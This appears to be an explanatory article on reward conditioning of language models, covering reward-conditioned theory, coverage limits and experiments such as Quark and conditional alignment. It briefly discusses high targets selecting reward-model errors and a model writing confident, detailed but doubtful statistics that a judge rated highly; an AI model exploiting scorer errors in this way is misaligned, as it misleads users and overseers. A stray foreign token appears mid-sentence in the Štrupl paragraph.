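# Whether language models can use numerical reward values placed in their prompts

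## What it means to put a reward value in a prompt

Reward conditioning is a way of steering a language model with a number. A person or program writes a score into the prompt next to the question, and the model should answer with text that would earn that score. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. With a separate score for each of several qualities, one model could in principle serve both someone who mostly wants a full answer and someone who mostly wants a safe one.

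A prompt of this kind looks roughly like this:

> How do I unblock a kitchen drain? R1 0.8 R2 4.0

R1 marks a score for harmlessness and R2 a score for helpfulness. The layout follows *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which puts angle brackets around the markers and gives each reward to one decimal place. The two numbers are target rewards, the scores the answer should reach. The obtained rewards are the scores the reward model then gives the answer. Controllability is how closely the obtained rewards follow changes to the target rewards in the prompt.

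A reward value enters the model the same way a word does. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into pieces, called tokens, and matches each one to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, gives the example of the name DeepSeek, which can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K, making its letters harder to count. A tokenizer might likewise split 0.8 into a 0, a point and an 8. The model then looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, and nothing in the format of these lists marks 8 as larger than 4. If a model treats 0.8 as a quantity between 0.7 and 0.9, it learned to do so from text.

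### Where the scores come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The training formula in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would leave the reward model exactly as good as before. A raw reward of 4.0 therefore means nothing without the scores of other responses for comparison.

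Both papers deal with this by rescaling the rewards in their data to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the drain prompt, 0.8 therefore means somewhat more harmless than average, and 4.0 means about as helpful as the scale allows, since Rewards-in-Context sets the ends of its scale at roughly plus and minus 4.

In ordinary RLHF, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score never appears in the prompt. Reward conditioning can replace this loop with supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts.

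Relabelling makes this possible. Developers take a recorded question and answer, score the answer with the reward models, and write the scores into the question. Suppose a poor answer about the drain earned 0.8 for harmlessness and −1.3 for helpfulness. The training example is then the drain question, followed by those two scores and the same answer. The poor answer is still useful for training because it shows what an answer that scores −1.3 for helpfulness looks like. After training, developers write the scores they want into the prompt and hope the model's answers match them.

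### Targets and preference weights

Users are more likely to express what they want as preference weights, for example by saying that helpfulness matters to them about twice as much as harmlessness. Few think in standard deviations of a reward model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which each objective has a nonnegative weight and the weights sum to one. The best model for a given user maximizes the weighted sum of rewards, averaged over prompts and responses, minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

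Here is a made-up case with three possible answers to one question.

| Answer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Weighted sum at 0.3 and 0.7 | Weighted sum at 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

C scores lower than A and B on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so no choice of weights makes it the best. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The weights determine which point on that front is best. A user who puts 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness should get B.

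A weight of 0.3 on harmlessness sets how much harmlessness counts relative to the other reward, not what score the answer should get. B scores 0.5, and the best answer to another question under the same weights might score 3 or −2. Targets set the scores to aim for, but they don't specify what the model should give up if it can't reach both, and it's easy to choose a pair of targets beyond the front.

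Rewards-in-Context uses a formula to convert the user's weights into reward targets. With two objectives, any weight of one half or more gets the top of the scale, and smaller weights get values that fall towards the bottom. On a scale from −4 to 4, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness gives a target of 4.0, and a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness gives 2 × 0.3 × 8 − 4 = 0.8. These are the values in the drain prompt at the start of this section. A linear conversion would have given 1.6 for helpfulness and −1.6 for harmlessness, but the method performed worse with it in the paper's tests.

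All of this arithmetic happens outside the language model. When such a system matches its users' weights well, the formula is partly responsible, so the match is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model can read the numbers.

### Payoff rules and scored histories

Numbers about reward turn up in prompts for two other purposes, and results about one purpose often get cited in arguments about another.

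A reward value in a prompt can set the stakes of a choice. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) puts a payoff rule in front of multiple-choice questions. Suppose the rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, −8 for a wrong one and 0 for refusing. A model that is 80% sure of its answer can expect 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 points from giving it, and should refuse. At 95% it can expect 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 points, and should answer. The break-even point is 8/9, or about 89%. The −8 is a penalty rather than a target. To use it, the model has to combine it with an estimate of its own chance of being right, which the prompt doesn't give.

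The same rule can take the form of a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1−t) for a mistake. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. If q is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

q − (1−q) × t/(1−t) = (q−t)/(1−t),

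which is above zero exactly when q is above t.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt value that falls between a target and a payoff rule. The user writes in the prompt what share of its answered questions the model should get right, and training enforces this with penalties built on the same formula. The value is a target for a whole run of answers, because a single answer can only be right or wrong.

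The other purpose is to report how earlier attempts went. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, give the model a scored history, which lists past solutions with their scores in ascending order, and ask for a better solution. In one of their small tests, the model had to find two hidden numbers, and a lower score meant a better guess. When the score fell as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), the sensible next guess was (8, 4), and GPT-4 was the best of three models at making steps like that. With a scored history, the model has to work out which attempts went well and what they had in common, without being given a particular score to aim for.

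Fine-tuning can directly teach a model to link a target with a kind of text. A payoff rule requires something like a calculation, and a scored history requires ranking. A model could easily manage one of these and fail at the others.

### Parsing, comparing and integrating

Researchers disagree about reward conditioning. *Rewards-in-Context* reported that a fine-tuned model obtained higher rewards when its prompts contained higher targets. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that language models "struggle to parse and integrate raw numerical reward signals", cited the models' known trouble telling whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, and replaced the numbers with a symbolic label.

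That objection runs together several abilities, and they can come apart.

Parsing a reward value means reading it as a quantity, for example reading 0.8 as eight tenths. A model that parses the number should treat 0.8 and 0.80 alike, and should not mistake either for 8 or for a version number.

Comparing means knowing that 0.8 is below 4.0 and above 0.7. A model may read 9.11 and 9.8 correctly and still put them in the wrong order, perhaps because 11 is larger than 8.

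Integrating means letting two numbers shape one response. With 0.8 for harmlessness and 4.0 for helpfulness, the drain answer should probably cover every method that works, including caustic cleaner, with a brief warning. With the numbers swapped, it should stick to hot water and a plunger, or suggest a plumber. With 4.0 for both, the model has to find an answer that is both thorough and safe, if there is one. A model that parses both numbers correctly but uses only the helpfulness number has failed to integrate them.

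When a model correctly identifies the larger of two numbers, that is decent evidence that it can parse and compare them when it has nothing else to do. It is little evidence of how the model would use a number that is one item in a prompt about something else, such as drains.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate that gap most clearly. They set the payoffs at 0 points for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, so that refusing is always the best move. When the prompt described only a gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93 to 99% of the time. When the same payoffs came with graduate-level science questions, they refused 6 to 42% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty combining skills. Habit may also contribute, since the models' training data includes many exam questions that expect an answer. Under either explanation, the models could handle the payoffs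 on their own but mostly did not act on them when they also had a question to answer.

A number can also change a model's output without the model treating it as a quantity. Hu and colleagues show one model answering a question about time management under three different scores. At 5.00 it wrote a long list of tips, at 0.00 it asked a short question back, and at −5.00 it produced an instruction to write Python code about differential equations, as if replying to somebody else.

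A model could respond differently to three far-apart reward values by learning a separate habit for each string. A scale from −4.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 has only 81 possible strings, so a model might learn what goes with each one without learning that the values have an order. With two rewards, there are 6,561 combinations. Many of those will be rare or missing in the training data, so separate habits become a much less likely explanation for good results.

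A more telling test is to change the number in small steps, or move it beyond the range used in training, and see whether behaviour keeps changing in the right direction. He and colleagues did both, training on targets up to 0.90 and testing at intervals of 0.01 up to 0.95. The share of questions the model declined rose steadily, with some fluctuation between neighbouring values, and kept rising past 0.90. The model therefore responded to the number more or less as a quantity, although the test involved only one number and one decision, whether to answer.

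If the model's text doesn't change at all when the reward value does, the model may be registering the number but making little use of it. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reversed the scores in a scored history, so that the worst attempts had the highest scores. The models' later attempts improved nearly as much as they did with the true scores. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had taken this kind of improvement as a sign that models learn from the scores.

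Another possibility is that training never taught the model to respond to the reward value. An earlier method for confidence targets, Explicit Risk Thresholding, had produced models that behaved almost identically whatever target the prompt set. He and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm rather than to an inability to read the numbers. The algorithm samples several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. Most groups contained only one or two different reward values. With one value, there is nothing to learn from, and with two, the division gives a penalty of 9 points the same effect as a penalty of 1 point. When they removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating the rest, a model with 4 billion parameters began to decline more questions at higher targets. When they restored the division, the difference between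 targets almost disappeared.

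## Theory: what conditioning on a reward can deliver

Reward conditioning began with programs that play games and control robots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a program learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead makes the desired reward an input. The program receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action.

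The training examples are labelled in hindsight. If a program wanders for ten steps and picks up 3 points, it has given a perfect demonstration of how to get 3 points in ten steps. Every stretch of a recording has its own length and reward, so Schmidhuber counts roughly half a million examples in a single run of 1,000 steps. Kumar, Peng and Levine, who had much the same idea at the same time, point out in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) that mediocre behaviour is a perfect example to copy if the aim is to match a mediocre reward. Relabelling a poor answer about drains with its own poor score applies the same idea.

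In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues tested this in a lunar-landing game. They asked one trained program for various returns (a return is the total reward over an episode). The correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98, although most of the later training had used episodes with returns close to the maximum.

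*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied reward conditioning to the architecture behind language models. It trained a GPT-style network on sequences of target returns, situations and actions to predict the next action. After each action, the method subtracted the reward just earned from the target. *RvS* (2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, put the various methods into one framework. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still presents reward conditioning as a way to learn from flawed demonstrations.

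### The conditioning formula

Let x be the prompt, y the response and r its score. The probability that a recorded example has response y and score r can be split in two ways:

p(y | x) p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Dividing by p(r | x) gives

p(y | x, r) = p(y | x) p(r | x, y) / p(r | x).

By Bayes' rule, p(y | x, r) is proportional to p(y | x) p(r | x, y), because the denominator, p(r | x), is the same for every response y. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression for actions in a game.

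A perfectly trained model samples from the responses in its training data, weighting each one by how likely it was to earn the target score. It does not search for the best way to earn that score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recorded answers about the drain scored 4.0 for helpfulness, and 15 of those 20 recommend caustic cleaner. With a target of 4.0, three quarters of the model's answers will recommend caustic cleaner.

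A language model has to apply the formula one token at a time. It multiplies each token's usual probability by the chance that the finished answer will have score r given that token, then divides by the chance before that token. If 10% of recorded answers start with "Call", and only 2% of those have score r compared with 5% of all answers, the probability of "Call" should fall from 10% to 4%. To get this right, the network has to predict from the first word how the reward model will score the finished answer.

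The formula also works when r is a list of several scores (*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The factor p(r | x, y) is then the chance that a response earns all of those scores.

Kumar and colleagues connect conditioning with ordinary reward maximization. RLHF aims, roughly, for the highest average reward from a model that stays close to the one that produced the data. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β allows more drift. Responses with the same reward get the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change, and all of the improvement comes from moving probability towards higher rewards. A perfectly conditioned model could reproduce this solution if given target rewards drawn in proportion to p(r | x) exp(r/β).

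With preference weights, r in the exponent becomes the weighted sum of the rewards. The user's weights then correspond to a distribution over targets that differs between prompts, because p(r | x) depends on the prompt x. Rewards-in-Context converts the weights into one fixed pair of targets, so it can only approximate this distribution.

### Lucky outcomes

The formula has an awkward consequence when the same response can earn different rewards. Here is a made-up dataset with two types of response and a reward of 0 or 1.

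| Type | Share of data | Chance of reward 1 | Share of data that is this type and earned 1 | Share of responses when the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 8% | 47% |

A is a poor choice, but it is so common in the data that it accounts for more of the successes than B does. A perfectly trained model with a target reward of 1 therefore still picks A about 53% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.53 × 0.1 + 0.47 × 0.8, or about 0.43. That is better than the 0.17 it would get by imitating all of the data, but worse than the 0.8 it would get by always choosing B. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes a perfect fit.

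In a more extreme example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the good action makes up 1% of the data and succeeds 99% of the time, while the bad action makes up the other 99% and succeeds 1% of the time. Conditioning on success chooses each action half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5, though always taking the good action would give 0.99. No other target return does better, because the only returns in the data are 0 and 1.

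Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem with a gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles, one of which sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. In theory, a model with a target of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. The Decision Transformer they trained averaged −0.02 at its best target, within the noise of the theoretical value. They also prove that a model can reliably reach a goal from its data only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about how the chance events turned out.

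They fix this by grouping recorded episodes so that an episode's group carries no information about luck, and labeling each episode with its group's average return. In the example above, every A would get the label 0.1 and every B the label 0.8, so a target of 0.8 would produce only B. In the gambling task, this raised the average return to its maximum of 1. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments in 2019.

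Another option is to repeat the cycle by generating new responses with a target of 1, relabelling them and training again. In the A and B example, the share of A would fall from 53% to 12% in the second round and 2% in the third. That example has only one decision, but *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated training on tasks with many steps. It proves that the訓練 converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments and, under some further conditions, stays near-optimal when there is a little randomness. Without those conditions, a tiny change in the environment can make performance change abruptly. The proofs assume unlimited data and no approximation error, so a real network could do worse.

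### When the score is a fixed function of the text

Most of this trouble goes away when a reward model scores the language model's responses, because it always gives the same prompt and response the same score. So p(r | x, y) is 1 for responses that score r and 0 for all others. Conditioning on r removes every response with a different score and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest, so any response the model samples has a score of exactly r.

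This assumption changes the result of the A and B example. Suppose 10% of the A responses and 80% of the B responses always score 1, and the rest always score 0. A model with a target of 1 still produces A 53% of the time, but it now produces only responses that score 1. Its expected reward rises from 0.43 to 1 because the score depends on the text, which the model can reproduce, and no longer on luck.

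It can do so only if it can tell which A responses score 1. A weaker model might learn only the difference between A and B. Scores within A would then look random to it, even though they are fixed, because it can't detect what they depend on. It would write ordinary A responses 53% of the time and end up with 0.43 again.

Text generation adds no randomness either because, as Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. But the score can still be partly random if it depends on something outside the response, such as which person rated it or what the user said next. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with partly random outcomes, and their objection would apply to a score for a whole conversation.

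Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which conditioning is guaranteed to work. The target must occur in the data with probability at least α from every starting point. Outcomes must be nearly deterministic, departing from the expected reward or next state with probability at most ε. And the target must stay consistent, falling by exactly the reward collected so far. Then, with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the average return falls short of the target by at most

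ε (1/α + 2) H².

For the noisy version of A and B, ε is 0.2, α is 0.17 and H is 1. The bound is therefore about 1.6, which guarantees nothing when the reward can't exceed 1. With a fixed score, ε and the bound are both 0. The third condition is easy to meet with text, because the reward arrives only at the end and the target can stay the same while the model writes.

### Coverage

That leaves the first condition, coverage. In theory, the target only has to occur in the data, however rarely. But a model learns from a limited number of examples, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the possible loss from imperfect learning grows in proportion to 1/α, so it doubles when the target is half as common.

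Few answers reach a high target. If standardized scores followed a bell curve, about three answers in 100,000 would score 4.0 or more. If two such scores were independent, about one answer in a billion would reach 4.0 on both, and fewer still if helpfulness and harmlessness are negatively correlated. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but a dataset can easily contain many high scores for each reward and no answer that scores high on both.

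The condition also applies to each prompt separately. A dataset may contain thousands of answers rated 4.0 for helpfulness but none about drains. To produce a very helpful answer about drains, the model then has to generalize from very helpful answers on other topics and ordinary answers about drains.

Longer tasks can make coverage much worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where learning the right first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes. In one of their experiments, a simulated point earned 1 in a central goal region and −1 in a ring around it. The recordings came from a random walk and almost none had a positive return, and the conditioned programs never learned to get one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal. Sodhi and colleagues accept that the exponential problem applies to text in principle, but argue that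 an existing language model can usually write a set of responses that includes at least one good one.

A related complaint is that conditioning cannot stitch together the good parts of different recordings. Suppose one recorded route starts well and ends badly, another starts badly and ends well, and they cross in the middle. Methods that estimate the value of each situation can join the two good halves, but conditioning on the return of a whole route generally can't. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, get around this by setting the target at each step to the highest return that any recording obtained from that situation onwards. They prove that the result is at least as good as with any target that meets the older consistency condition.

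Language models probably gain less from choosing the target again at each step. Sodhi and colleagues hypothesize that text generation forms a tree, since two different openings never lead to the same text so far, and that there are therefore no separate paths to stitch together. On a tree with fixed scores, the best score still reachable stays the same as long as the model follows the path towards it, so choosing the target again at each token changes nothing. Choosing the first target well does carry over to language models. The target can be the best score that answers to this particular prompt have reached, rather than 4.0 for every prompt.

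### Is the number doing more than marking good examples?

A developer who only wants good answers could discard the low-scoring ones and train the model to imitate the rest, with no reward in the prompt. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared this approach with the Decision Transformer, which takes a desired return as input, on robot tasks where the reward comes only at the end. A small network that imitated the top 10% of recordings beat the Decision Transformer on 7 of 9 walking and running datasets. The average scores were 78.2 and 75.4, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. They argue that when the reward is either success or failure, the return in the input only marks which recordings are good.

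Low-scoring data can still be useful. Chen and colleagues found filtering about as good as conditioning when data was plentiful, but much worse when it was scarce. In the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the usual data, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100, while imitating only the top 10% of that data scored 28.5. Sodhi and colleagues expect conditioning to win only when the discarded data contains information the starting model lacks, which may be uncommon for a language model trained on a great deal of text.

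These comparisons all test a single high target. A conditioned model that does well on them may have learned only to distinguish good from bad. Conditioning has a clearer advantage when different users want different scores, because filtering produces only one model.

### Requests beyond the data

When no response in the data has the target score, p(r | x) and the numerator are both 0, so the formula is undefined. The model's output then depends entirely on how the network generalizes.

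There are reasons to hope that conditioning on a reward generalizes sensibly to rewards outside the training data. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of someone who hits a ball a few times at different strengths and should then understand that making it go faster takes a harder hit. Chen and colleagues report that in the Atari game Seaquest, setting a target above the best return in the data sometimes produced a return higher than that best. But they claim this only for some games, and no theorem guarantees it. How far Rewards-in-Context can generalize beyond its own data also has to be determined by experiment.

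Upside-down reinforcement learning has a safeguard against requests that are too ambitious. Srivastava and colleagues asked the program for returns somewhat above the average of its best episodes so far, then added the new episodes to the training data, labelled with the returns they actually earned. When the program fell short of a request, it could therefore learn from a correctly labelled example of the result. A language model fine-tuned only once on relabelled data doesn't get this correction.

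### High targets and errors of the reward model

A fixed score can still be wrong, because the reward model overrates some poor responses.

The numbers for A and B also apply here. Let A be answers people would dislike and B answers they would like, and suppose the reward model scores 10% of A and 80% of B as 1. With a target of 1, a perfect model obtains 1 every time, so its controllability is perfect, but people would dislike 53% of its answers.

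Higher target rewards select responses with larger scoring errors. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both following bell curves centered on zero, and quality accounts for three quarters of the variance. A score of 1.0 then consists, on average, of 0.75 quality and 0.25 error, while a score of 4.0 consists of 3.0 quality and 1.0 error. If large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the top scores may be mostly error.

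Methods that learn an estimate of future reward and then optimize it exploit the estimate's mistakes. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the Decision Transformer avoids this problem because it doesn't optimize a learned estimate. That reasoning fits their experiments, where the returns came from the games themselves. But when a reward model supplies the scores, its mistakes are already in the training labels. Conditioning on those scores probably still does less harm than optimizing the reward model directly, because within the range of the data it only repeats overrated responses that are already there. The theory doesn't limit the damage outside that range.

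### Eighty-one labels

The conditioning formula doesn't require r to be a number. If every score were replaced with a code word, such as "walnut" for 0.8 and "pigeon" for 4.0, a perfectly trained model would produce exactly the same responses. Sodhi and colleagues came close to doing this when they sorted returns into bins and gave each bin its own token.

The 81 possible scores between −4.0 and 4.0 are then just labels. If a model learned a separate response to each one from enough examples, its obtained rewards would match the targets perfectly, and a graph of obtained against target reward would be a straight line. Such a graph is good evidence that reward conditioning works for those values, which may be all a developer needs, but it is hardly any evidence that the model treats the scores as numbers.

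The results from games don't establish whether language models can use a reward in the prompt, because the two kinds of model receive the number differently. The Decision Transformer multiplies the return by a learned list of weights, so the input for 0.8 lies between those for 0.7 and 0.9. A language model receives the number as tokens and must have learned the order of the values from text.

A network may not use a number well even when the number is a proper numerical input. Srivastava and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train plain networks that received the command alongside the situation. They got reliable results only after letting the command multiply other signals inside the network, which made it hard to ignore. Kumar and colleagues made a similar change for the same reason.

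However, learning each of the 81 reward values separately would be inefficient, and a language model starts with some knowledge of decimals. The inefficiency is much greater with two rewards, where 100,000 training examples provide only about 15 for each of the 6,561 pairs. A model might also take an intermediate approach, such as using only the sign and the first digit, which would make 1.1 and 1.9 the same request.

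Several tests can show whether a model treats reward values as separate labels or as quantities, and the most direct is to leave some values out of training. A model that has learned separate labels will have learned nothing about a missing value, while a model that reads quantities should obtain a reward between those it obtains for the neighbouring values. It's better to leave out everything from 2.0 to 2.9 and check whether the rewards obtained there fall between those for 1.9 and 3.0 than to leave out 2.3 alone, since a model could treat 2.3 like the other strings that begin with 2.

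Results for reward values that were not in training should also come in the right order. A developer could train only on multiples of 0.5 and then ask for 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A model that falls back on the nearest familiar label will give two groups of similar results with a jump between them. A model that uses the numerical values should give results that rise with each value, allowing for noise. Checking the order of values that were all in training is a much weaker test, because a model that had learned each value as a separate label would also pass.

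Another test is to change the reward's format, for example by writing 0.8 as 0.80 or "eight tenths". If the model still responds correctly, that is strong evidence that it treats the reward as a quantity. Failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since fine-tuning on one rigid format can make a model handle any other format badly, even if it does treat the reward as a quantity in the original format.

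The code-word argument also suggests training a second model as a control, on the same data but with the labels shuffled so that 0.8 always stands for −2.3, 4.0 for 1.1, and so on. If the second model does as well as the first, the numerical meaning of the labels contributed nothing. If it needs far more data or handles rare scores worse, the first model made some use of the order of the numbers.

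When prompts specify two rewards, a developer can leave certain pairs of values out of training while still including each value in other pairs. If the model is then prompted with the missing pairs and its outputs receive the specified rewards, it has met two targets in a combination that was not in its training data. It may still have learned each value only as a label, rather than as a quantity.

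## Training experiments with one reward in the prompt

In a top-value test of reward conditioning, researchers put the best score in every prompt and check whether the answers are good. In a whole-scale test, they also request low and middling scores, and compare each requested score with the score the answers receive. The following made-up example uses three models trained on answers scored from 1 to 10.

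| Target reward | Obtained by model A | Obtained by model B | Obtained by model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Model A follows the number in the prompt, model B has learned only to tell "good" values from "bad" ones, and model C ignores the number and always writes good answers. All three would do equally well in a test that uses only the top value. Comparing them with a model trained on the same data without scores would usually identify C, which should do no better than that model because it ignores the scores. The comparison wouldn't distinguish B from A.

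Most of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 were top-value tests.

### Two labels

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the coarsest kind of reward, one with two values, during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict ordinary text. They split documents into sentences, or code into lines, and scored each piece automatically. They put a token meaning "good" before each piece that reached a threshold and a token meaning "bad" before the rest. A sentence that just missed the threshold therefore got the same label as one that scored far below it.

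The model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts with the "good" token and scored them with the classifier that had labelled the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. They ran similar experiments on leaks of personal information and on style errors in Python code. Discarding bad documents worked better for Python style, but only labelling was on the Pareto front between clean text and general ability in all three tasks.

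Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, so a single score at the start of a long answer may be a fairly weak signal. Labels also worked much better when used throughout pretraining than when added in later fine-tuning, and the other early experiments described here all used fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues generated their test texts only with the "good" token.

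The dialogue experiments by Sodhi and colleagues also used only two labels, because the reward was either 0 or 1, although their method allows any number of bins. The model suggested replies for customer service agents and similar assistants. A reply received a reward of 1 if, by an automatic measure, it was close enough in meaning to the agent's real reply. The training data contained the real reply to each message and five generated ones. These are the shares of new replies that received a reward of 1, for a model with 82 million parameters trained on 80% of the data.

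| Dataset | Trained on all replies, no label | Trained only on replies that earned 1 | Trained with labels, prompted with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (retail) | 28.5% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| MultiWoz (travel and leisure) | 16.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| TaskMaster-3 (cinema tickets) | 45.0% | 45.3% | 46.0% |

The label helped a little on every dataset, but discarding the failures did about as well. The obtained rewards also fell far short of the target of 1. Much of that shortfall probably arises because the reward depends on what a particular agent wrote, which the model has no access to, so two equally sensible replies can earn different rewards by luck.

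*RC-GRPO* (2026) still uses two-valued rewards. It fine-tunes agents that call software tools, with a high-reward or low-reward token before each of the agent's turns, and then continues with reinforcement learning. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pretraining labels "good" and "bad" with 844 features of the coming text, each of which a user can request, rule out or leave open. The features reach the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter. Castillo and colleagues argue that when a model has to infer the kind of text from its context, whoever writes the context controls what it infers. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts better than comparable models steered by ordinary prompts. A target reward written in a prompt has the same problem, because it is one short string among many.

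### Five labels

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used a finer scale. Its method generates texts, scores them and sorts them by score into equal-sized groups, usually five. The model trains on texts from every group, each preceded by its group's token, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. It then generates new texts using the highest-scoring group's token, and these join the pool before the next sorting.

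Lu and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 large with prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They added the top token to each test prompt and generated 25 continuations. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. Training on the top group alone reduced toxicity further, but made the text less fluent and much more repetitive. Including the poorer texts apparently helped the model keep producing ordinary language.

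Using more groups also reduced toxicity. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the top group being more selective with nine groups than with five, so that its token stands for better text. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model benefits from a more precise scale.

Lu and colleagues' main Quark results come from the top token, but they also measured toxicity for the other four. At every stage of training, toxicity fell in order from the worst group to the best. In this small test, the model therefore used the whole reward scale.

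However, it passed without using any numerical values. Each token was a new vocabulary entry with no built-in order, and the results were in order because the training texts were.

The scores each token stood for also changed during training, because Lu and colleagues re-sorted the whole pool after each round. The top token meant "among the best fifth so far". As the pool improved, toxicity fell for all five tokens, including the worst. A written target of 0.8 has a more stable meaning as long as the reward model stays the same.

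Separate tokens have a practical advantage over written scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the tokens for toxic groups before releasing a model, which would make toxic text harder to request. Developers can't do the same with written scores, because the model needs those digits for other purposes.

### A decimal score

Hu and colleagues wrote the reward as a decimal, in a method they call conditional alignment. The score follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, immediately before the first word of the answer. For an answer with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the training loss is

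−Σ log p(xᵢ | prompt, score, earlier tokens of the answer).

This is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss with the score added to the input. Training never involves generating an answer, scoring it and comparing that score with the target.

Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 instructions and answers, then applied each method to another mixture of about 100,000 examples, drawn from the instruction data and from human comparisons of answers. They tested the resulting models on 160 prompts, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

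| Method | Use of the reward | GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | Discards answers with scores of 0 or below | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives better answers more weight in training | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | Puts the score in the prompt | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | Trains on new answers to raise their scores | 7.02 | 730 |

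Human reviewers also ranked conditional alignment about level with PPO and above the other methods. Matching PPO with around 9% of the compute was a strong result for 2023, and it shows that the score in the prompt was useful.

The comparison with filtering and reward-weighted regression is less impressive, because both made weak use of the reward. Filtering kept every answer with an above-average score. If the scores followed a bell curve, the answers it kept would average only about 0.8, whereas the conditional model had a target of 5.0. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each answer's loss by exp(r/5), so an excellent answer with a score of 2.5 counted only 2.7 times as much as a terrible one with −2.5. A stricter filter or steeper weights might have closed some of the gap.

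The ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy. The human reviewers judged richness, clarity and friendliness, and deliberately left out truthfulness. A high target reward can easily produce text that looks well researched, whether or not it is. When asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the conditional model answered 200 million, credited the figure to a report by the International Telecommunication Union and added several paragraphs of statistics. The PPO model's figure works out to about 49 million. GPT-4 gave the conditional model's answer 9 out of 10 and praised its detail.

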